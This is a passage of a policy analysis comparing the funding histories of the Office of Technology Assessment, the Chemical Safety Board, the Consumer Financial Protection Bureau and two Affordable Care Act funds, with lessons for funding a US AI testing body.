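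According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA's appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. For most of OTA's existence, the annual appropriations acts capped its staff, and the cap was 143 from fiscal 1985. OTA supplemented its staff with contractors and had about 200 people near the end.

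### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers for the first time in four decades in November 1994, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The House subcommittee that funds Congress left OTA out of its bill for fiscal 1996. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who sat on OTA's board, proposed preserving it within the Library of Congress with $15 million.

According to the American Institute of Physics policy bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the House first backed Houghton's version over a more generous one, 228 to 201, then rejected adding it to the bill by a single vote, 213 to 214. Democrats accused the leadership of ignoring two members who were trying to vote. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to repeat the vote the next day, June 22, and OTA won 220 to 204.

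But the Senate rejected a similar rescue on July 20 by 54 to 45, although the sponsors included the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). A week later, negotiators from the two chambers dropped OTA from the final bill, which members could only accept or reject whole. The House majority that wanted to keep OTA was now in the position of the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. It would have had to defeat the entire budget for Congress to save a $15 million item.

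President Clinton vetoed the bill, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before it had finished funding the rest of the government. He later signed an identical bill. OTA had already closed on September 29. The final bill provided $6,115,000 for an orderly shutdown, according to the Congressional Record. The Congressional Research Service counts $3.6 million in new appropriations, so the rest presumably came from OTA's unspent funds.

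Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, told the House, "I admit OTA has done a good job," but argued that the Congressional Research Service and GAO could do the same job. In the June debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), he added that Houghton's plan would take $16.5 million from the Library and prevent a quarter of the cataloging its new holdings needed. Robert Walker, the chairman of the House Science Committee, thought OTA's reports often arrived after members had made up their minds. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker, later argued that members should talk to scientists directly.

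Another reason, according to Keiper, was that many Republicans thought OTA was too liberal, though few said so in public. In the 1980s it published three skeptical studies of President Reagan's ballistic missile defense plan, which Democrats used to argue for scaling the program back.

OTA's defenders answered that no other office did this work. Representative Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, and OTA cost less than that. The duplication argument looks weak in hindsight. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told the *Los Angeles Times* that his agency, which had shrunk to 3,500 people, lacked the expertise for most of OTA's high-technology reports. The newspaper's *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) also quotes a manager at the Congressional Research Service who agreed that her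 agency could not replace OTA.

### A law with no money behind it

Congress never repealed the 1972 act. OTA's duties, its board and its director's six-year term are still in the US Code, so in principle a single appropriation could bring it back.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, also lost its funding in 1995 but kept its statute. Congress restarted it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

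OTA's supporters have tried much the same thing for twenty years without success. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 to authorize $20 million a year. In 2004 the House rejected his amendment to build up similar expertise at GAO by 115 to 252 (AIP, *Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability*, 2004). A 2016 amendment for just $2.5 million lost by 179 to 223. The closest attempt came in 2019, when the House passed a bill with $6 million for OTA, but the final act left the money out. One reason these attempts fail is that each needs a majority in both chambers, and OTA stays closed by default.

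Meanwhile Congress built a partial substitute at GAO through instructions in committee reports. The work started in 2001 with up to $500,000 for a pilot study, which became a 2002 report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. A few years later Senate appropriators told GAO to do only assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported. GAO published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to April 2020, fewer than OTA produced in an average year. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO set up a larger science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140.

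GAO's assessments also depend on a yearly appropriation, but the people who write them work in a large agency whose audits Congress needs. A member who dislikes one assessment cannot close the office by deleting one budget line.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 but did not fund it for years, and the board did not begin work until 1998. In the meantime, the Clinton administration had the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigate major accidents.

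The Board has just over 40 employees, who investigate the country's worst industrial accidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. It cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but companies tend to do so, according to TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet.

President Trump proposed eliminating the Board's funding in each year of his first term and has done so twice in his second, but President Biden did not. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025), a post on an industry blog, explains that the president cannot disband the Board alone because a statute establishes it, but he can urge Congress to stop funding it. No statute gives the US center the same protection.

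| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | $0 each year | Voted $11m to $12m a year |
| 2026 | $0 | House committee $8.2m, Senate committee $14.4m, final $14m |
| 2027 | $0 | House committee $8m; no final bill; stopgap to December 11 |

The fiscal 2026 request came closest to a shutdown order. OMB argued that the Board duplicated the work of EPA and OSHA, as Control Global's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025) reports, and wanted its funding permanently canceled by September 30, 2026. The Board had to request zero dollars for itself, according to The Spokesman-Review. The plan assumed that the Board would start closing during fiscal 2025, before Congress had voted, according to *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025) from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists.

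Congress ignored the plan. The Senate committee approved its bill, with the Board's money intact, by 26 to 2, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. The House committee's bill cut the Board by more than 40% but did not end it. The final $14 million was part of the same January 2026 law that funded the US center. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* gives the votes as 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. These margins are weak evidence of support for the Board because members were voting on several departments' budgets at once. The committee figures are better evidence, and they show the Senate protecting the Board and the House willing to shrink it.

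For fiscal 2027, the Chemical Safety Board again forwarded a request for no funding, this time to "streamline functions across government" (*Budget Request FY 2027*). In May 2026 a chemical storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). On June 3 the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 35 to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give the Board $8 million, $6 million less than the year before, according to the committee's Democrats.

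The current continuing resolution favors the Board. It funds the Board at last year's rate, which comes to about $2.8 million for the 72 days to December 11 and would come to $14 million if a stopgap covered the whole year. The Board's opponents in the House would do better if Congress passed a regular appropriations bill.

### Why one died and the other survived

The clearest difference between the two bodies is who wanted to close them. In 1995, the chairmen who wrote the bill in both chambers wanted to close OTA. The Chemical Safety Board's opponent has been the president, who can propose zero funding but cannot write it into the bill. A yearly vote protects a small office from a hostile White House as long as appropriators support or at least tolerate the office. It does not protect the office from the appropriators themselves, even when a majority of the House supports it.

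The party balance fits this better than it fits Carpenter and Lewis's finding that closures are more likely under one-party government. OTA died under divided government, and the Board survived unified Republican government in 2017 and 2018 and again in 2025 and 2026. OTA belonged to Congress, so control of the White House mattered less than the new congressional majority's promise to start with cuts to Congress's own budget. Closing a whole agency showed that the majority was serious, though it saved only about $22 million a year.

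The two bodies also had different users. OTA worked mainly for committee chairmen, who were Democrats for most of its life, and the large class of new members in 1995 hardly knew it existed. Keiper concludes that it had no dedicated constituency among junior members. The Board's work reaches factory managers, safety officers, unions and the towns around the plants. Accidents also renew its support, because each one gives some members of Congress a local reason to keep it. The January 2026 law let it continue investigating a deadly explosion at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania. In June 2026 it was investigating chemical disasters in West Virginia when the Maui News published *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*.

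Those users lobbied for the Board. *Chemical Safety Board Funding*, from the Institute of Hazardous Materials Management, which certifies people who handle dangerous substances, describes how the Institute and many other organizations lobbied the House and Senate after the administration proposed no funding, until the Board had $14 million. Lobbyists have an interest in claiming victories, but nobody did anything comparable for OTA. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) praises the Board for independent investigations and notes that, unlike a regulator, it issues no citations. This lack of power seems to help the Board politically, since it gives companies less reason to want it closed.

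Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that OTA's neutrality doomed it. Because OTA refused to endorse legislation, it made few enemies but also built no group that would fight the cuts. The essay suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. That seems unlikely in 1995, because openly siding with the Democrats would have made OTA an even easier target for the new majority, and Republicans most resented the reports they saw as partisan. The essay's stronger point is that nobody outside Congress depended on OTA. The Board also takes no side between the parties, yet it has plenty of defenders.

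Critics accused both bodies of duplication in nearly the same words. Appropriators accepted the charge once and rejected it repeatedly, so it did not decide either case.

Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. Like OTA, the US center does much of its work for a few powerful clients, in its case the White House and the AI companies. Like the Board, it has outside groups that ask appropriators for money, and a serious AI incident could strengthen its case for funding, as the accident at Longview does for the Board. It currently has the president's support, which the Board has lacked for years.

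### Whether the threat changed the work

Most of the evidence on OTA comes from its former directors' recollections. In 1977 and 1978 the director, Russell Peterson, stopped members of OTA's board from placing their own aides on its staff. He later recalled that a senator privately threatened to halve the budget if he did so. Peterson answered that he would rather have half the budget and a credible office. He went ahead, and OTA's funding continued to grow. Peterson resigned in early 1979 after a quarrel with Senator Hatch over plans for a study of population growth that mentioned contraception. Sixteen years later Hatch was among the senators who tried to save OTA.

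His successor, John Gibbons, kept OTA out of controversy by having its reports present options without recommending any. This shaped what OTA published, but the yearly vote may not have been the cause. The board controlled OTA's studies and could remove its director, and it would have kept both powers under a standing appropriation.

The missile defense reports are the best sign that OTA did not soften its findings to protect its funding. After the first, in 1984, the Pentagon and the White House objected strongly, and conservatives accused OTA of bias. OTA published a more balanced study the next year but still offered supporters of missile defense little hope, and in 1988 it concluded that the system could stop at best a modest fraction of Soviet missiles. For most of that time, OTA's critics did not control the committees that funded it. They still resented the reports when they took control,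 and the yearly vote gave them a chance to act on that resentment.

Budget pressure did push OTA to try to work faster. When Roger Herdman became director in 1993, board members warned him that budgets would tighten and that reports had to come out sooner. He reorganized the programs and cut the number of managers. There is no good evidence on whether reports then came out faster, and critics were still calling OTA too slow two years later.

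The evidence is thinner for the Chemical Safety Board. EPA's inspector general, who also audits the Board, warned in 2018 that repeated proposals to eliminate it made it harder to hire and keep staff. A budget threat could plausibly slow investigations this way even if Congress never carried it out. But the Board was slow before the threats began. In 2013 the same inspector general found that it needed to finish its investigations sooner. Vacancies also hurt the Board, which had only one of its five members from 2020 to early 2022. The president and the Senate fill those seats, so a secure budget would not have solved that problem.

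In June 2025, the Board responded to the White House's recent proposal to close it by publishing a video promoting its work. No inspector general, GAO report or former employee is known to have shown that the Board dropped a case or softened a finding to please the members of Congress who vote on its funding. Nor has anyone compared its investigations in years when a president wanted to close it with those in other years.

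## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, funded outside the yearly vote

The Chemical Safety Board stays open because Congress keeps voting to fund it against the president's wishes. In 2010 Congress tried to spare the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that yearly vote. The Bureau writes and enforces rules for mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other consumer financial products. Unlike an AI testing body, it can fine companies, and many of those companies and much of the Republican Party have wanted to shrink or close it since it opened. Its funding has therefore faced harder attacks than a small testing office's probably would.

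### How the Bureau gets its money

The Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Each quarter the Bureau's director decides how much is "reasonably necessary" for its work, taking into account money left over from earlier periods. The Fed's governors then "shall transfer" that amount from the system's "combined earnings." Under this wording, in the U.S. Code's *Funding; penalties and fines*, the Fed has no say over the sum.

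Congress limits how much the director can request from the Fed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025), the cap was 10% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses in fiscal 2011, 11% in fiscal 2012 and 12% from fiscal 2013. Those expenses were $4.98 billion, so the 12% cap began at about $598 million. It then rose each year in line with the pay and benefits of state and local government workers. Because the base year never changes, the Fed cannot lower the cap by cutting its own spending.

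Dodd-Frank also exempted the Bureau from most of the usual budget controls. The appropriations committees may not review the transfers, and OMB may not apportion the money. Unspent funds stay available indefinitely. During the 43-day shutdown of 2025, the Bureau could keep paying its staff without a new law.

The Fed normally sends its profits to the Treasury, so a dollar that goes to the Bureau costs the government as much as a dollar of ordinary appropriations. The Bureau's defenders are therefore misleading when they argue, as they often do, that it costs taxpayers nothing. So is a federal judge's 2025 statement that "not one penny" of its funding came from taxpayers.

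Congress also gave the director a five-year term and barred the president from dismissing the director without cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020, so a president can now replace the director at will. The funding rules did not change, and the director alone still decides whether to request money.

### Why Congress kept the appropriators out

In its report on the 2010 bill, the Senate Banking Committee called funding independent of the appropriations process "absolutely essential" to a financial regulator. It described this need as a hard lesson from the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), a small agency that had supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group, later relied on the "absolutely essential" passage in court.

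Those two companies paid OFHEO's costs, but OFHEO could not spend their payments until Congress appropriated the money each year. In 2004, while OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounting, Senate appropriators proposed withholding $10 million until the agency had a new director. In its May 2006 report on the investigation, OFHEO accused Fannie Mae's management of using its contacts in Congress to bring about that kind of pressure. OFHEO was describing its own adversary, but the proposal to withhold the money was public. The episode closely resembles the danger that Barkow's argument implies for a body testing AI models.

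Congress replaced OFHEO in 2008 with an agency that can spend its fees without a yearly vote. Congress funded the Bureau through the Federal Reserve instead, which also meant that the Bureau did not have to rely on payments from the lenders it regulates.

### The payday lenders' lawsuit

The Bureau's opponents then challenged its funding. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds CFPB Funding Structure Constitutional* traces the case to 2018, when the Community Financial Services Association of America, a trade group for payday lenders, sued over one of the Bureau's rules. The part still in dispute barred lenders from trying again to withdraw money from a borrower's bank account after two failed attempts in a row. The lenders argued, among other things, that the rule was void because the Bureau had no lawful funding to write it.

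The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury except "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." In October 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Bureau's funding violated this requirement. The judges accepted that other agencies are funded outside the yearly vote, but they objected to the combination at the Bureau. It took its money from the Fed, which is itself outside appropriations, chose its own amount up to the cap, and could do so indefinitely without review by the appropriations committees. In their view Congress had given away its power of the purse, and they threw out the Bureau regulation challenged in the case. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in February 2023. A month later the Second Circuit rejected the same argument in a different lawsuit.

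On May 16, 2024, seven Supreme Court justices upheld the bureau's funding in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd*. Clarence Thomas, one of the most conservative justices, wrote for the majority. He defined an appropriation as a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes, and Dodd-Frank specifies both.

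Thomas supported this definition with history. England's Parliament and the early American legislatures often granted money without fixing an exact sum. The first Congress let customs officers and the Post Office run on what they collected, with no yearly vote. The Constitution limits appropriations for the army to two years, which would be pointless if every appropriation already had to be short. The lenders had complained that the Bureau set its own budget, but Thomas answered that Congress had set it through the cap, and that the director could only choose to draw less.

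Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, added that Congress had continued this practice since the founding, so the Bureau's funding would have fitted in at any point in American history. Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that judges should not add limits on Congress's power that are not in the Constitution.

Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Neil Gorsuch. He thought the majority's definition was so loose that Congress could let an agency draw as much as it wanted from any named source forever. Like the Fifth Circuit, he focused on the combination of features in the Bureau's funding. He answered the customs and postal examples by pointing out that those officers were paid from fees for services they provided, which naturally limited their income.

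### What the ruling allows an AI body

After this decision, Congress could give an AI testing body a standing budget without much constitutional risk. It could appropriate a yearly sum from the Treasury with no expiry date, let the body spend fees, or let its director draw what the work requires up to a limit. Congress would not need to route the money through the Fed or give the appropriations committees a role. Including a cap would be safer, because Thomas relied on the Bureau's cap in answering the lenders, and the Court has not ruled on a scheme without one.

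The decision gives the Bureau's funding limited protection. It upheld Congress's right to create such funding, but under the same reasoning Congress can reduce or end it. The decision also did not address what happens if a director draws no money.

For six years, companies could argue in court that the Bureau's unusual funding law made its rules invalid. The payday lender Ace Cash Express later used another funding argument to try to end an enforcement case against it, without success. An AI body that only published test results would give fewer companies grounds to sue, but one that licensed models or imposed penalties could expect similar challenges to its funding.

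### Requests against the cap

Until 2025 the cap mattered less than the person asking. The Congressional Research Service compared the Bureau's requests with its cap.

| Fiscal year | Cap | Requested from the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $498m | $161m |
| 2013 | $598m | $518m |
| 2018 | $663m | $381m |
| 2024 | $785m | $729m |
| 2025 | $823m, cut to $446m in July | $494m, all before the cut |
| 2026 | $467m | At least $221m |

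The early gap between requests and the cap reflects an agency still hiring. In 2018 the gap was deliberate, as Mick Mulvaney, President Trump's appointee as acting director, asked for nothing for one quarter and spent $120 million of the Bureau's reserves. He could defend this under the law, since the director is supposed to take leftover money into account. Requests then grew every year, and by 2023 they were only $30 million below the cap. The Bureau had 1,758 employees in 2024.

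I predicted that a standing budget would shrink in real terms. The Bureau's mostly did not, because Congress indexed its funding cap to pay. The cap rose by 38% between 2013 and 2025 without a vote.

 Even so, after adjusting for rising costs, the Bureau's spending only passed its 2017 level in 2024.

House Republicans repeatedly added provisions to their spending bills that would have put the Bureau under a yearly vote, but none became law. The appropriations committees did obtain disclosure requirements in the fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026 spending acts, which make the Bureau post its transfer requests online and send them to certain committees. Dodd-Frank let the Bureau ask appropriators for extra money until 2014, but the Bureau never did.

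### The director who would not ask

In early 2025 President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, and made Russell Vought, the head of OMB, acting director. Dodd-Frank had kept OMB from apportioning the Bureau's money, but the law did not bar the head of OMB from running the Bureau.

Chopra had already drawn $494 million for the first half of the fiscal year. Vought announced that he would ask for no more, calling the Bureau's reserves "excessive." Mulvaney had made the same argument on a smaller scale, but Vought's team was also canceling contracts, closing offices and preparing to dismiss nearly everyone. In March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington found "a hurried effort to dismantle and disable the agency entirely," according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Preliminary injunction granted in case against illegal CFPB shutdown*, and ordered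 a halt.

Congress then cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 expenses in the reconciliation law of July 4, 2025. That lowered the fiscal 2025 limit by 46%, from $823 million to $446 million. An earlier Senate version would have set the cap at zero, but the parliamentarian advised that it broke the Byrd rule. The final bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Opponents of the Bureau had failed for more than a decade to change its funding through ordinary bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate.

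Even under the smaller cap, the bureau received money only if its director asked for it. On November 7, 2025, the Office of Legal Counsel (2025), which advises the executive branch on the law, gave Vought a reason not to ask. It concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits and that the Fed had none to transfer, so the director should instead report the shortage to Congress and the president. The Fed had been losing money since September 2022 because higher interest rates made it pay banks more on their deposits than it earned on its bonds. This reading of the law had circulated among conservative lawyers since those losses began, and the Federalist Society's *The Fed Still Can't Legally Fund the CFPB* put the accumulated losses at $172 billion.

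The best argument for this reading comes from the drafting history. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) points out that the House's 2009 bill would have funded the Bureau from the Fed's "total system expenses," and that Congress replaced that wording with "combined earnings." On this view, Congress wanted the Bureau to receive part of the money that would otherwise have gone to the Treasury, and when there is none, the Bureau must ask for an appropriation.

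A serious weakness of this reading is that it would make a consumer regulator's budget depend on interest rates, so a rapid rise could close the agency for years. Senators who thought independent funding essential are unlikely to have intended that. Every earlier director read the phrase as gross revenue, and Chopra kept drawing money throughout the Fed's losses.

Three district courts rejected the theory:

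- On December 30, 2025 Judge Jackson ruled that it did not excuse the Bureau from her injunction. Fortune (2025) quotes her describing it as an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the agency.
- In March 2026 Judge Davila in California ruled for three nonprofit groups that rely on the Bureau. By then the Fed had recently returned to profit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026).
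- On September 25, 2026 Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon ruled for a coalition of state attorneys general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought* summarizes her holding that the director has a legal duty to request funds, that "combined earnings" means revenue before expenses, and that refusing to ask violated the separation of powers.

Vought complied with the first ruling before the Bureau ran out of money. He requested $145 million for the quarter on January 9, 2026, and $75.8 million for the next quarter on March 30. At the second rate, the Bureau would draw about $303 million a year, roughly a third less than the reduced cap allows. A court can order a director to request funds, but the director still largely decides how much is "reasonably necessary."

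### Staff, and the position in December 2026

The Bureau's staffing was in dispute at the same time as its funding. In April 2025 an appeals panel let the Bureau dismiss employees it had individually judged unnecessary, and within days the Bureau sent layoff notices to about 1,400 people. Judge Jackson blocked the layoffs. A panel sided with Vought in August, but the full appeals court set that decision aside in December and restored the block, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB* (2025).

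In the spring of 2026 the Bureau's leaders proposed a smaller cut of 53%. They now cited the lower cap as the reason, and warned that at current staffing the Bureau could run out of cash as soon as October. In June the full court declined to let the cut go ahead and sent the new plan to Judge Jackson. The court has not decided how far a president may shrink the agency without Congress.

By July the warning had disappeared. Banking Dive reports that the Bureau's finance chief told Judge Jackson it had enough money to keep its current staff indefinitely, as long as its costs rose no faster than pay. The staff had by then fallen by more than a third, from about 1,750 to about 1,100, while the courts were blocking mass layoffs. The finance chief credited savings and natural attrition, but the leadership was also ordering employees in other cities to move to a new Washington headquarters with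 room for about 550 people, or lose their jobs.

Vought's term as acting director ended on August 1, and Mark Paoletta, the Bureau's chief legal officer, took over. The Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson, the president's nominee for the permanent post, on a party-line vote on September 17. In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging the full Senate to confirm him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson*, 2026). Judge Jackson has paused her review of the layoff plan until 60 days after Johnson's confirmation or January 3, 2027, whichever comes first. The injunction stands, the Bureau can draw money from the Fed, and its funding cap is a little over half what the 2010 formula would allow.

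### Whom the design kept out

The Bureau's founders designed its funding to protect it from the kind of pressure that appropriators had put on OFHEO, and the design worked. No appropriations subcommittee has ever cut the Bureau's budget or withheld money to remove its director. The Bureau has also never had to wait for a late spending bill, as the US center for AI testing has every year since it was founded.

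The CFPB's funding design did not stop a majority in both chambers and a willing president from cutting the bureau's funding cap through a budget law. No standing appropriation could have prevented this, since one Congress can't bind the next. But reconciliation made the change much easier than the bureau's founders probably expected. They relied on the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which reconciliation can bypass for provisions such as a cap on mandatory spending. An AI body with mandatory funding would have the same weakness, and few voters would notice a cut.

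A hostile director was a greater danger to the Bureau than the lower cap. The Chemical Safety Board's managers also had to request zero dollars, but Congress ignored their request and voted $14 million. The Bureau's requests go to the Fed, which must transfer what the director asks for and cannot transfer more. By removing Congress from the yearly decision, Dodd-Frank removed the only institution that could have overruled the director without a lawsuit. The effect resembled impoundment, except that the money never reached the agency.

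Congress could write a better law for an AI body by having the Treasury transfer a fixed sum every October without a request. A director who wanted to underfund the office would then have to leave money visibly unspent. Congress could also list the director's required duties. The lawsuits against Vought succeeded partly because Dodd-Frank gives the Bureau specific tasks, such as running a complaint system whose data the states use, and because people outside the Bureau depended on that work. If a testing office reports confidentially to companies and the White House, there might be nobody outside its own staff with grounds to sue.

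### Is the Bureau accountable?

The Bureau's critics argue that it answers to nobody for its funding. In the 2024 ruling, Thomas observed that the yearly process forces most agencies to keep pleading with Congress for money, which the Bureau does not have to do. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Bureau includes budget information in its reports to Congress, but Congress does not formally review or approve the budget. The director has nearly sole control over spending, and the budget has swung with each change of leadership. Vought made the critics' case from inside the agency in July 2026, when he told a House committee that the Bureau should not "exist in its current form" and asked for tighter limits on its funding, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

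Defenders reply that Congress has many other ways to supervise the Bureau. The director reports to Congress and testifies twice a year, and members often ask about the budget. GAO audits the accounts annually, and an inspector general shared with the Fed has examined the budget at Congress's request. The Senate must confirm a permanent director. Congress can also overturn individual rules by a simple majority, as it did in 2017 with a rule that protected customers' right to join class actions against banks.

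The defenders are right that Congress never lost control, as the cap cut proves. But Congress used that control once in fifteen years, on a party-line vote, whereas a yearly process would have made both parties negotiate over the Bureau every fall. The critics' account fits the years before 2025 better than the years since, because Vought, the official who answered least to Congress, wanted to eliminate the Bureau. Hearings and audits could expose what he was doing, but they couldn't make him request the money. With a yearly vote, a majority in Congress could have provided the money without his request, though OMB, which he also ran, would still have controlled its release.

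## Two health funds created with mandatory money in 2010

Four months before it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, which set up two more funds outside the yearly appropriations vote. The Prevention and Public Health Fund pays for vaccination, anti-smoking work and similar programs, and has no end date. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund, which was due to close after ten years, mainly supports an institute that compares medical treatments to find out which work better.

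Through fiscal 2023, the permanent fund received about half of the money in its original schedule. In fiscal 2024, the temporary fund received more than in any year of its first decade. The same Congress created both funds in the same law, so comparing them is about as close to an experiment as budget law offers. But the funds also differ in size, purpose and legal form, and no single feature can explain the whole gap.

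### Half of the planned money

Public health groups had wanted prevention funding that did not depend on appropriators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024), the Senate health committee first proposed $80 billion over ten years. The final law provided $15 billion, starting at $500 million in fiscal 2010 and rising to $2 billion a year from 2015 on. Under *42 U.S.C. § 300u–11*, the money was "authorized to be appropriated, and appropriated," so it needed no further vote.

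| Fiscal years | Planned in 2010 | Received | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | $2.25bn | $2.25bn | 100% |
| 2013–2017 | $8.75bn | $4.67bn | 53% |
| 2018–2023 | $12.0bn | $5.36bn | 45% |
| 2024–2029 | $12.0bn | $9.1bn scheduled | 76% |

Congress has changed the fund's schedule five times, reducing its total money each time. The first law, in February 2012, extended a payroll tax cut and took $6.25 billion from the fund for fiscal 2013 through 2021. Obama signed it less than two years after signing the law that created the fund. Later laws took $3.5 billion in 2016, $750 million in 2017, $1.35 billion in 2018 and $1.1 billion in 2022. The five laws together removed about $13 billion of the $35 billion planned through 2029. The fund was originally due to reach $2 billion a year in 2015 and is now due to reach it in 2030.

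These laws mostly used the cuts to pay for something else. A permanent appropriation is a convenient offset because cutting it can produce savings in all ten years that the Congressional Budget Office counts, and cutting future years takes no money from programs today. The February 2018 law, for example, gave the fund $400 million more for fiscal 2019 through 2021 but took $1.75 billion from the next six years.

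Automatic cuts reduced the fund further. The first, in 2013, took $51 million, or 5.1%, according to the CDC's *The Prevention and Public Health Fund*. By 2023 the cuts totaled $671 million. The CDC, the national public health agency, has received more than four-fifths of the fund's money.

### How appropriators came to steer a mandatory fund

The 2010 law let the secretary of health and human services choose which programs to fund, within the broad limits of "prevention, wellness, and public health activities." In fiscal 2012 the department put $226 million into Community Transformation grants, which paid for local projects such as better sidewalks and support for farmers selling healthy food. Some members of Congress objected to the projects and to the secretary's freedom to choose them.

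In 2013 the secretary moved $454 million, almost half of the fund's money for that year, to the agency that runs Medicare, to help people enroll in the law's new insurance plans. The CDC's share fell from $809 million to $463 million. The department argued that insured people get more screenings and control chronic illness better, so enrolling them would help prevent disease. Both supporters and opponents of the fund objected, but the secretary did not need Congress to vote on the transfer.

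The 2010 law already gave appropriators a way to respond, since it says the two Appropriations Committees "may provide for the transfer of funds" to eligible programs. Since fiscal 2014, Congress has divided the money program by program in a table that accompanies the yearly health spending act. Congress has made the table binding by ordering the secretary, in the act itself, to follow it and forbidding any other transfer. It ended the Community Transformation grants in the first table.

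Once the committees controlled how the fund was divided, they could use it for costs they would otherwise have had to cover from annual appropriations. Suppose a subcommittee wants $600 million for vaccination and has to keep all its programs within a fixed total. If it takes $400 million of that from the prevention fund, the $400 million does not count against the total, and the subcommittee can spend that much more on, say, medical research. Vaccination still gets $600 million, and prevention as a whole gains nothing.

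The figures suggest that appropriators used the fund's money to replace ordinary appropriations. The fund's contribution to the CDC's vaccination program rose from $160 million in fiscal 2014 to $419 million in 2023, when it made up 61% of the program's money. In 2016 appropriators moved $104 million of cancer work off the fund and put $114 million more of the fund's money into vaccination. The substitution may have begun before they took formal control of the fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Health Service (PHS) Agencies* reports that the CDC's ordinary budget fell by $741 million in fiscal 2011, while its total fell by only $6 million, because money from the Affordable Care Act and other sources filled the gap.

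The law contained a weak safeguard. Transfers had to increase a program's funding "over the fiscal year 2008 level," which did not rise with prices. Inflation made this requirement easier to meet each year, and appropriators could cut a program's ordinary appropriations for years without falling below the 2008 level.

The fund was meant to provide "expanded and sustained" investment, and it has supplied between 7% and 13% of the CDC's core budget every year since 2010. After inflation, however, that budget has never passed its 2010 level of $9.62 billion. This does not prove that appropriators cut the CDC's ordinary funding by a dollar for each dollar the fund supplied, because Congress capped ordinary spending from 2011 and the CDC might have lost more without the fund.

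The recipients did get some stability. Every year from fiscal 2015 to 2023, the fund paid $12 million for youth suicide prevention and $27.7 million for programs for older people. Inflation slowly reduced the value of these fixed amounts, as predicted for a standing budget, while Congress was also cutting the fund's total.

### A research institute outside the government

The trust fund's main recipient is the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), probably the closest American model for a body that evaluates AI systems. It pays universities and hospitals to test products and methods already in use, publishes the results and has no power over what anyone sells. One of its studies compared aspirin with heparin, an injectable blood thinner, for preventing clots after a fracture. Patients did about as well on aspirin and were more likely to keep taking it, according to GAO's *Comparative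 Effectiveness Research* (2025). By December 2024 the institute had funded 950 studies.

PCORI is a private nonprofit corporation. GAO's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute* (2026) describes it as "neither an agency nor an establishment" of the government, so no cabinet secretary can rename it or give its staff a new mission. Unlike Natcast, the chip research nonprofit, PCORI is also named in its founding statute.

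In its first decade the trust fund had three sources of income, which the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Extended Through FY2029* sets out:

- a fixed appropriation, which reached $150 million a year in 2012;
- a charge on health insurers, and on employers that run their own health plans, of $2 for each person covered;
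- a transfer from Medicare, also $2 a person after the first year.

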